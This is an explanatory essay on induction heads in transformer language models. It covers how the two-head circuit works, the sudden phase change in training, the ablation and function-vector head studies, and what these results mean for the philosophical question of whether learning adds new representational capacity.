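# Induction heads: does their sudden formation in transformers show that networks gain new representational capacities?

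## Transformers, training and what "new capacity" could mean

An induction head is a small component that forms inside transformer language models, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It continues patterns that have already occurred in a text. If a story has mentioned a "Mrs Pellow" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that the model assigns to "Pellow". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads form abruptly early in training, and that models become much better at using the earlier part of a text during the same short period.

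That abruptness bears on an older dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether a learner can come to represent something it previously had no means of representing, or whether learning only picks among possibilities that its design already allowed. The question is hard to state for a neural network without some idea of what the network computes and what training does to it.

### What a transformer computes

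A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a network's architecture, meaning how its layers connect, and the values of its weights together determine what it does. Developers choose the architecture, and training sets the weights. Much of the philosophical dispute depends on this distinction.

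The transformer is one such architecture. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Essentially all large language models are now based on it, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base model), and adds numbers that encode the token's position in the sequence, so that later computation can use word order.

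The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and adds what it computes to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. It is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer adds information to it, and any later layer can use that information. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

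A transformer layer usually contains a feed-forward network and several attention heads that run in parallel. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. The attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and they are the only part of the model that does.

A head makes three vectors out of each token's entry in the residual stream, by multiplying that entry by three matrices of weights. The products are a query, a key and a value. A library gives a rough picture: the query is like a reader's request, the key is like the label on the spine of a book, and the value is like the book's contents. To update the token at position $i$, the head compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into attention weights:

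$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that very large scores would make the adjustments during training extremely small. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the divided scores for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the head "attends" mostly to the first position. It adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The calculation leaves out later tokens, because a model with access to the next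 token would not have to predict it.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's work can be split into two parts. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form.

The number of layers limits what a transformer can compute. Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it can reproduce the frequencies of token pairs ("Barack", then "Obama"). Adding one attention layer lets earlier tokens influence the prediction too. Induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers, because they depend on what a head in an earlier layer has written into the residual stream.

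### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, so the model's predictions are almost worthless at first. The developers feed it text and score each prediction with a loss, a number that is lower for better predictions. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

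Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each weight, a computer calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then shifts every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the list of those calculated effects, and $\eta$ is the step size. The process then repeats on another batch of text. Vaswani and colleagues used a refinement of this method called Adam and trained their base models for 100,000 steps, which took 12 hours on eight processors.

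Developers supply an architecture, a large amount of text and a loss, but nobody writes a rule for copying repeated patterns or includes one in the loss. An observer can also learn little from the loss about the mechanism that ends up lowering it. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring from "this system was optimised to predict the next token" that "all this system does is predict tokens". Some facts about a model, such as the limits of having too few layers, follow from its design before training begins, but others can be learned only by studying the trained network.

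Researchers can also study how a network changes during training by saving checkpoints, or snapshots, each a copy of all the weights at one moment. Running the same test on each checkpoint shows when a behaviour appears. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers this way, saving dozens of snapshots of each. Developmental psychologists have nothing comparable, because they can't save a working copy of a child at each age.

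### Two senses of in-context learning

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but its performance still depends on what the prompt contains. In-context learning is improvement in the model's predictions that comes from information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Researchers use the term in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In the few-shot sense, in-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, and the model supplies the French. Interest in this grew after 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 proved able to do translation, arithmetic and question-answering from the prompt alone.

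The other sense applies to ordinary text and doesn't involve a specific task. Tokens late in a passage are on average easier to predict than tokens near its start, so the loss falls as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues adopted this definition and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. A big drop between the two means that the model makes good use of what came before. They chose this definition because it is more general than any particular task, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. The loss might fall because the model can copy a name from an earlier paragraph, or only because 500 tokens show more clearly than 50 that the text is a legal contract.

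Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the fall in loss over a passage follows predictably from training a model to predict the next token. Training text comes from many sources, and each token in a passage is evidence about which source the passage came from. A model that predicts well has to use that evidence. Their argument explains why in-context learning should arise, but it does not imply that it arises smoothly. In experiments on artificial data, they too found an abrupt change in the loss as induction heads formed.

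Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "learning". Olsson and colleagues mention that some researchers prefer the term "metalearning", and note that it controversially implies that the model acquires a new ability from the prompt, when it may only be "locating" one it already has. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) counts it as learning when a prompt contains a truly novel definition and the model uses it to answer questions correctly. The same disagreement arises, on a much larger scale, over what happens to the weights during training.

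### Three things "capacity" can mean

When a network starts doing something it could not do before, has it gained a new way of representing its input, or has training only put existing representations to use? A representation is, roughly, an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses accordingly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that learning can never add to the basic things a mind can represent, and his critics have tried for half a century to show how it could. The question is hard partly because "could not do before" has several meanings.

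Suppose someone buys a programmable pocket calculator with an empty memory, and the next day enters a program that works out the monthly payment on a loan. The calculator's expressive range, meaning everything it could compute under some program that fits in its memory, has not changed, since the loan program would always have fit. Its current ability has grown, because it can now turn any sum, interest rate and term into a payment. What it does on a given input is a narrower matter, such as the number it displays for one particular loan. That number may be wrong because the owner mistyped the rate, or right by luck because the program has a fault that doesn't affect this loan.

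A transformer's expressive range is everything its architecture could compute under some setting of the weights. If $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes with weights $\theta$, the range is the set of all $f_\theta$. The network's current ability is the single function $f_\theta$ given by its current weights, over all inputs, and its behaviour on a given input $x$ is $f_\theta(x)$. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ but not the set. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, by the psychologists Rule and Piantadosi (2025), makes the general point that training changes a neural network's weights, but the possible weights were there from the start.

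Mathematicians can prove that expressive range seriously limits what some transformers can do. For example, results surveyed by Kolaitis and Sengupta imply that a transformer cannot correctly decide, for strings of every length, whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s if its arithmetic has a fixed number of digits and it writes out no intermediate steps. This holds whatever its weights. The obstacle disappears if the number of digits grows slowly with the length of the string. In theory, a transformer that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can imitate any computer program. So whether a transformer can do a task depends partly on what one counts as part of the architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that relating such proofs to the behaviour of real trained models remains a central challenge for the field.

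Current ability is harder to define than the calculator example suggests. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the field has no rigorous conception of a capability and describes two candidates. On the first, a model has a capability over a set of inputs if its outputs are correct across that set. On the second, it has the capability if some circuit inside it can do the task, even if that circuit is never active. These definitions can give different results. For example, a half-trained network might contain a working copying circuit whose contribution the rest of the network outweighs, so that it can copy by the second definition but not the first.

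Behaviour on a single input is the easiest of the three to observe, but it is the weakest evidence. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that completes "To be or not to" with "be". The model may have memorised the line from Shakespeare, or it may have copied the word that followed "to" earlier in the line, as an induction head would. Both produce the same output, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help.

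Aristotle drew similar distinctions in *On the Soul* between a person who can be called a knower because humans can learn, a person who has learned grammar, and a person who is using that grammar now. He took human nature as given, whereas people choose a neural network's architecture.

If capacity means expressive range, training never adds any, even when induction heads form. If it means current ability, nearly every training step adds or removes a little, and the formation of induction heads is at most a large instance of something routine. Both answers follow too easily from the definitions to settle a dispute about representation. The loan program shows why. It gives the calculator a new ability, but it consists entirely of additions, multiplications and other operations the machine could already perform, so it adds nothing primitive, meaning nothing that isn't built from what was already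 there. The calculator also got the program from an owner who already understood loans, whereas gradient descent has no such owner.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which sense matters, a debate that began over children's concepts before induction heads were discovered. In *Innate and Learned* (2014), the philosopher Georges Rey distinguishes having a concept from manifesting it, and doubts that evidence about which concepts children manifest, and when, bears on the expressive power of their minds. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replies in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) that "possession" in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty". She argues that if possessing a concept only means that one could end up using it after some process of development, then everyone possesses at birth every concept they will ever use, which even opponents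 of innate ideas can accept. For Carey, questions about expressive power concern the concepts available for thought now and the actual mechanisms that add to them.

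## How an induction head works

Carey's question about the mechanisms that add to a mind's resources is hard to answer for children because psychologists have to infer them from behaviour, but researchers can work out a small transformer's mechanisms from its weights. Elhage and colleagues did this for induction heads, using simplified two-layer models without feed-forward networks.

### Two heads and four tokens

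If a model has to predict the token that follows A B C A, and the letters could stand for any tokens, the usual statistics about which words go together don't help. The only useful clue is that B came after A last time. An induction circuit uses that clue to predict B in two steps, with a different attention head for each.

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at position 2 then contains a vector for the token B and a vector encoding that the previous token was A.

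| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Match with the query for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | $b$ |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | 0 |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" | 0 |

The previous-token head can find the right position using only the position vectors. Elhage and colleagues explain that if these vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, moving one step along the text rotates the vector by a fixed amount. The head's query and key matrices can include that rotation, so each position's query matches the key of the position before it.

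The note also has to be distinguishable from the token itself, since "A is here" and "A was just before" call for different predictions. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the previous-token head as copying the earlier token's vector "after a remapping". The head's value and output matrices turn the vector for A into a different vector, which later layers can treat as "A, one step back". In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the same arrangement in his own two-layer models. He found that the previous-token head moves the information into a new part of the residual stream, and that the induction head's weights convert it back when they make the comparison.

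The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the notes. Only the note at position 2 matches, so the head attends to position 2, which holds B. It then copies B by adding a vector to position 4 that raises the model's score for B as the next token.

How much attention B gets depends on the strength of the match. Let $b$ be the match score at position 2, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, and let the other three positions score 0. Each of those three adds $e^0=1$ to the bottom of the softmax, so the attention on B is

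$$\alpha_{42}=\frac{e^b}{e^b+3}$$

The head's attention weight on B is 0.25 at $b=0$, 0.48 at $b=1$, 0.87 at $b=3$ and 0.98 at $b=5$. At $b=0$ the circuit is useless because the head spreads its attention evenly. A fills two of the four positions, so a head that copied in those proportions would favour A over B. At $b=3$ the mixture is 0.87 of B, 0.09 of A and 0.04 of C, which clearly favours B.

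The same match score gives B less attention in a longer text. With 50 non-matching positions instead of three, $b=3$ gives B only 0.29 of the attention, and it takes a score of about 8 to get back to 0.98. A working induction head therefore needs a large gap between the scores of matches and non-matches. It also needs a position to attend to when nothing matches, because the attention weights always add up to 1. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text. Its value vector is small, so the heads add almost nothing to the prediction.

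### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues use "QK circuit" for the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and "OV circuit" for the value and output matrices, which determine what it moves. At position 2 in the example, the QK circuit uses only the note about A, and the OV circuit uses only B. They show how separate the two circuits are with a thought experiment. The model runs once while every attention weight is recorded, then runs again with the weights fixed at those values. In the second run, an attention-only model's output is a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens.

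A later head can draw on an earlier head's output in its query, its key or its value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two movements of information into one, so two heads that each move information one step can together move it two steps. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, which chaining movements can't reproduce. The induction head uses K-composition because its keys draw on the previous-token head's output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this as the typical arrangement.

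In the simplest version of the circuit, the match score for a head at position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=t_i^{\top}\,W\,t_{j-1}$$

Here $t_i$ is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 for all others. $W$ is a table with a row and a column for every token. We get it by multiplying the weights along the path through both heads. The formula picks out the entry for the current token and the token before position $j$. If the diagonal entries are large and the rest are close to zero, the score is high exactly when those two tokens are the same. In the example, the diagonal entry for A is $b$.

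The circuit gets B from earlier in the text rather than from a table entry that links A to B, so it can complete a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues stress that this distinguishes it from a model that has memorised which words follow which.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues. If these are mostly positive, tokens tend to promote themselves, which both matching and copying require. In their two-layer model, the matching and copying tables of every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues. They noted that this could seem circular, because they had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but replied that strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues.

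Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later reported a bug that complicated the selection. The software had miscalculated composition, and the faulty measure responded especially strongly to induction heads. The reply still holds, because the faulty measure also depended on the size of a matrix and not the sign of its eigenvalues. But the original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, while the corrected one shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

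### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head has to compute its keys directly from each token and its position, because no earlier layer has added information about the preceding token. An induction head needs that information. For example, it should attend to B in A B D C A and to C in D B A C A, because those tokens follow the earlier A.

In both passages, though, B is at position 2, C is at position 4 and the current token is an A at position 5. A first-layer head therefore computes the same score for B in both passages, and the same score for C. Whatever its weights, the ratio of its attention on B to its attention on C is the same in both. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note an exception for one-layer models whose vectors are exponentially wider. Olsson and colleagues also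 built a variant in which each key blends in the preceding token's key, and a single layer was enough.

Ordinary one-layer models also copy, but more crudely. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by the eigenvalue measure. Such a head uses general statistics about the current token to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and raises their probability. It can't use what came before those tokens in this particular text. Elhage and colleagues describe these models as tables of "skip-trigrams", three-token patterns with a gap after the first token, such as "keep … in mind".

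Even these tables have systematic errors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it copies the same information from "keep" whether it attends from "in" or "at".

### The definition and the prefix-matching score

Reading a circuit off the weights is practical for a model with two attention layers, but not for one with 40 layers and feed-forward networks in between. When Olsson and colleagues turned to models of that size, they defined induction heads by behaviour. A head counts as one if it shows two properties on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

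- **Prefix matching:** it attends to earlier tokens that came straight after a copy of the current token.
- **Copying:** its output raises the score of the token it attends to.

The random tokens rule out memorised phrases. They also rule out heads that copy whatever would plausibly come next, like those in one-layer models, because no random token is more plausible than another.

Prefix matching has a simple score. In the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, the test generates $n$ random tokens, usually 50, and repeats them once. For each position in the second copy, it records how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, and then it averages:

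$$\text{prefix-matching score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_{i,\,i-(n-1)}$$

For A B C A B C, the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the second A, which follows the first C. A head with a match score of 3 and zeros elsewhere would get about 0.83. On the standard test with 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would get about 0.01. Olsson and colleagues instead repeated 25 random tokens four times after a start token and averaged over ten such sequences.

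*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) shows what a high score looks like in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. During the first copy of the sequence, the model's strongest induction head attends mostly to the start token. Once the second copy begins, the head attends mostly to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, which appears as a clean diagonal stripe in a chart of its attention.

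A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how much a head raises the token it attends to compared with other tokens. An induction head must score well on both prefix matching and copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that were good at prefix matching but had negative copying scores, so they are not induction heads. The scores form a continuum, so the cutoff is partly a choice. In the small attention-only models, however, the behavioural scores agreed well with measures taken directly from the weights.

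### How much the simple circuit explains

Real heads do more than the A B C A example suggests. Scherlis tested this by replacing the attention patterns in his two-layer models with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one step back recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would add. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for longer matches, where A B C … A B leads to C, added another 10%.

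Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues tested the simple circuit more strictly in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They first listed the paths through a two-layer model that the circuit uses. They then ran every other path into the induction heads on a different, randomly chosen text, so that those paths carried no useful information, and measured how much the loss on each token changed. A score of 100% means that the loss never changes, and 0% means that the explanation is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. The simple circuit scored 28.2%.

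They raised this to 73.5% by adding paths in stages. Part of the gain came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads evidently use as well. Some came from matching up to three recent tokens instead of one. The largest gain in the final stages came from a separate behavior they call "parroting," in which one of the two induction heads also attends to words that tend to recur in a text, whatever came before them.

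In the test, induction also led to a wrong prediction. In an article that mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, the full model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". With part of its induction mechanism disabled, it gave "Jazz" a higher probability.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Scherlis replaced only the attention patterns, not what the heads copied. But both indicate that these heads mainly match one token and copy its successor, and that the same weights also acquired other uses in training. In large models, some of these heads match by meaning as well as by exact token.

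### A second route in GPT-2

The behavioural definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different one, which passes information through the induction head's query instead of its keys. Ji-An and colleagues describe the steps. In the sequence A B C A, a duplicate-token head in an earlier layer attends from position 4 to the earlier A and copies that token's position, 1, into the residual stream at position 4. The induction head builds its query from this information and shifts it forward by one, so it attends to position 2 and copies the B there, as before.

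The query route works only if position information is in the residual stream, where a head can copy it. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream at the start. The small models trained by Elhage et al. and Olsson et al. give position information only to the queries and keys, so they can't use this route. The many later models that use rotary position encoding can't use it either, for the same reason.

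The two routes differ in when the earlier head acts and what it passes on. On the key route, the earlier head writes the identity of the preceding token at every position, whether or not anything later matches it, so position 2 already holds "the token before was A" when the second A arrives. On the query route, the duplicate-token head finds the first A only once the second arrives, and it passes on the first A's location.

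Ji-An and colleagues note that the query route closely resembles an established model of human memory. After recalling a word from a list, people tend to recall the word that came just after it. According to the model, recalling a word brings back the context in which it appeared, and that context cues the neighbouring words. In their comparison, the position vector corresponds to that context.

GPT-2 small also uses the key route. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a case in which a previous-token head in layer 4 feeds an induction head in layer 5. Both routes end with attention on B, so a high prefix-matching score can't show which one a head uses. To find out, researchers have to trace the earlier heads' outputs.

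## The sudden change in training and what induction heads cause

Olsson and colleagues followed each of their 34 transformers through a single training run to find out when the induction circuit appears and what else changes then. The smallest had a single attention layer and no feed-forward network, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They built the one- to six-layer models for the study, trained each on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of it, one every 50 steps. For the bigger models, which Anthropic also used in other projects, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, mostly at doubling intervals.

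### The phase change

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" mainly measures in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, called the in-context learning score. Early in training the score is below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it climbs to about 0.4, and it stays there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with 1.16 times at 0.15 nats.

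More than three quarters of the final score forms in this window, which for the large models comes 1–2% of the way through training. The prefix-matching scores of the heads that become induction heads rise sharply at the same time. The loss curve also has a small bump there. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here its fall steepens for a while, which happens nowhere else in training. Olsson and colleagues point out that the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing it. A visible bump therefore means that predictions have changed across a lot of ordinary text.

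They also looked at which predictions changed. For each snapshot, they recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each list of 10,000 losses to the two dimensions along which the snapshots differ most. Plotted in these dimensions, the snapshots form a path that turns sharply during the phase change.

In one-layer models, by contrast, the in-context learning score stays low, no head becomes an induction head, the loss curve has no bump, and the training path doesn't turn.

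The training schedule could have caused the sudden change, because developers adjust some settings during training. Olsson and colleagues lowered weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, but their small models had already changed at 1 to 3 billion. The step size was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the change, but the one-layer models followed the same schedule and showed no such change. The text could also have caused it, since all models trained on a given dataset received the same tokens in the same order. However, the change developed in the same way in small models trained on books alone. Its timing varies between studies, and Aoyama and colleagues later found that they could predict it from the batch size and the length of the training passages.

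Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the sudden change in training. Most of the differences were at repeated tokens. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens and occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting the last token, "leys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the changed model expected it again.

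The mistake is better evidence of induction heads than the improvement is. Getting better at English in general would not explain why the model does worse on "Mrs Potter", but an induction head would cause exactly this error. Still, this is only one passage, and Olsson and colleagues offer it as an illustration rather than as systematic evidence.

### Moving the phase change

Olsson and colleagues worried that induction heads and the improvement that accompanies them might have a common cause. Perhaps the phase change is the point at which a model first learns to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Induction heads would then be only one result of the change, and the other mechanisms might account for much of the improvement.

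They tested the link by changing the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, the key at position $j$ carries information about the preceding token only if a previous-token head has put it there. In what they called a "smeared key" model, each key is a mixture of two:

$$k_j^{\text{new}}=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. In the sequence A B C A, the new key at position 2 contains part of the key for A, so the query from the final A can match it without an earlier layer. The value at position 2 still comes from B, so the head copies B as before. A single head can now do what the whole induction circuit does.

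If induction heads are the main cause of the jump in the score, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through a phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If they are one cause among several, part of the improvement should come earlier and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and in two-layer models the improvement came earlier than usual.

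This also counts against the worry about a common cause, at least in small models. A one-layer model has no second layer to pass information to, so learning to connect layers can't have caused its jump. Being able to match on the preceding token was enough. But Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. In larger models, they wrote, other mechanisms might add to induction heads or replace them later in training.

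### Removing the heads

The most direct test is to remove a head from a trained model and see what gets worse, which is called ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations across the heads and training snapshots of their small models. In the models without feed-forward networks, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

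Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. The score is a difference between two losses, so it can rise while the model as a whole gets worse. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either by ordinary means or by copying. On this account, when the ordinary means are damaged, the model relies more on copying, and the gap between its losses on early and late tokens widens.

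The results were similar for small models with feed-forward networks, but harder to interpret. In-context learning there might come from attention heads and feed-forward layers working together, so removing a head is a less reliable way to measure its contribution. Removing heads one at a time can also hide the importance of heads that duplicate each other. A few results also did not fit the pattern. For example, in a six-layer model with feed-forward networks, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others, and the researchers could not explain why.

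"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its large models because they would take too much compute. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer. The paper estimates that the total compute grows with the number of weights to the power 1.33, so a full set of ablations would take about 10,000 times as much compute for its 13-billion-weight model as for a model with 13 million weights.

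For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples. Its largest model has heads that pass the random-token test for induction heads and also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching words when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. These heads make it plausible that induction heads do a lot in large models, but a handful of examples can't show how much.

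Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims, and the grades get weaker as the models get bigger:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

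"Medium" may be too generous a rating of the evidence for the large models. Four of them have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one snapshot falls inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. With so few points, two gradual changes could easily look like a single sudden one. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence is weaker evidence with only 15 points in time. Their alternative explanation is also most plausible for large models because these have many more heads. Other mechanisms that link layers could form during the phase change and together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

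After the phase change, the in-context learning score settles at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights, but the same mechanism may not account for it in both. Large models predict better at every position, and they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Because their loss is already lower by then, a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain and may need other mechanisms. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues are more confident that induction heads explain in-context learning just after the phase change than at the end of training.

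### Function-vector heads

All of these experiments used the in-context learning score. In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples, which is what most people find impressive about language models. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads were behind much of this ability too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* on 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and found that another kind of head matters more.

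Two groups, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues, had already found that certain heads output a vector that encodes which task a prompt is demonstrating. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as pairing countries with their capitals. They then take a prompt for the same task and shuffle the answers among its examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything. Finally, they put the saved average in place of the head's output and see whether the correct answer becomes more likely:

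$$S=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a$ is the saved average. Heads with a high $S$ are function-vector heads. An induction head finds a particular token in the prompt and copies it, while a function-vector head supplies something closer to "give the capital", which the rest of the model can apply to a country that isn't in the examples.

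The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores hardly overlap. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated, and in most models function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads. So removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information.

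Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did little damage, and in models with more than a billion weights it did no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

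The results were different for the in-context learning score. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. So part of the disagreement with the 2022 study comes from using different measures. In models with fewer than 160 million weights, removing either kind of head changed the score little more than removing random heads did. This fits less well with the strong ablation results of 2022, but those were strongest in models without feed-forward networks, which all of Yin and Steinhardt's models have.

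### Do induction heads come first for a reason?

Few-shot learning could still originate in induction heads if function-vector heads develop from them. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots of seven of the models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply and then levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many heads that finished as function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

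Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction is a simple mechanism that a model learns first and that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This fits the order of events and the finding that induction heads become function-vector heads but not the reverse, although some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Alternatively, heads that seem to switch may carry out induction and something else at once, and their induction scores may drop only because their attention spreads over more uses. However, removing function-vector heads with no notable induction score does substantial harm, which counts against this second explanation. Training snapshots give only indirect support for either one. As a better test, Yin and Steinhardt suggest interfering with induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

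Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion weights in the ordinary way and a second one with a changed loss. The second model received the same text, but a token didn't count towards the loss if it and the token before it had occurred as a pair earlier in the passage. These are the tokens that an induction head could predict, and they made up 31.7% of the training text. The second model's training therefore did little to reward copying.

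The second model mostly didn't learn to copy. At step 5,000 it correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model, in which the same number of randomly chosen tokens didn't count in training, reached 93.5%, so the second model copied poorly because of which tokens were left out, not how many. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8. In the second model only one head passed 0.8, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Six of that model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would raise.

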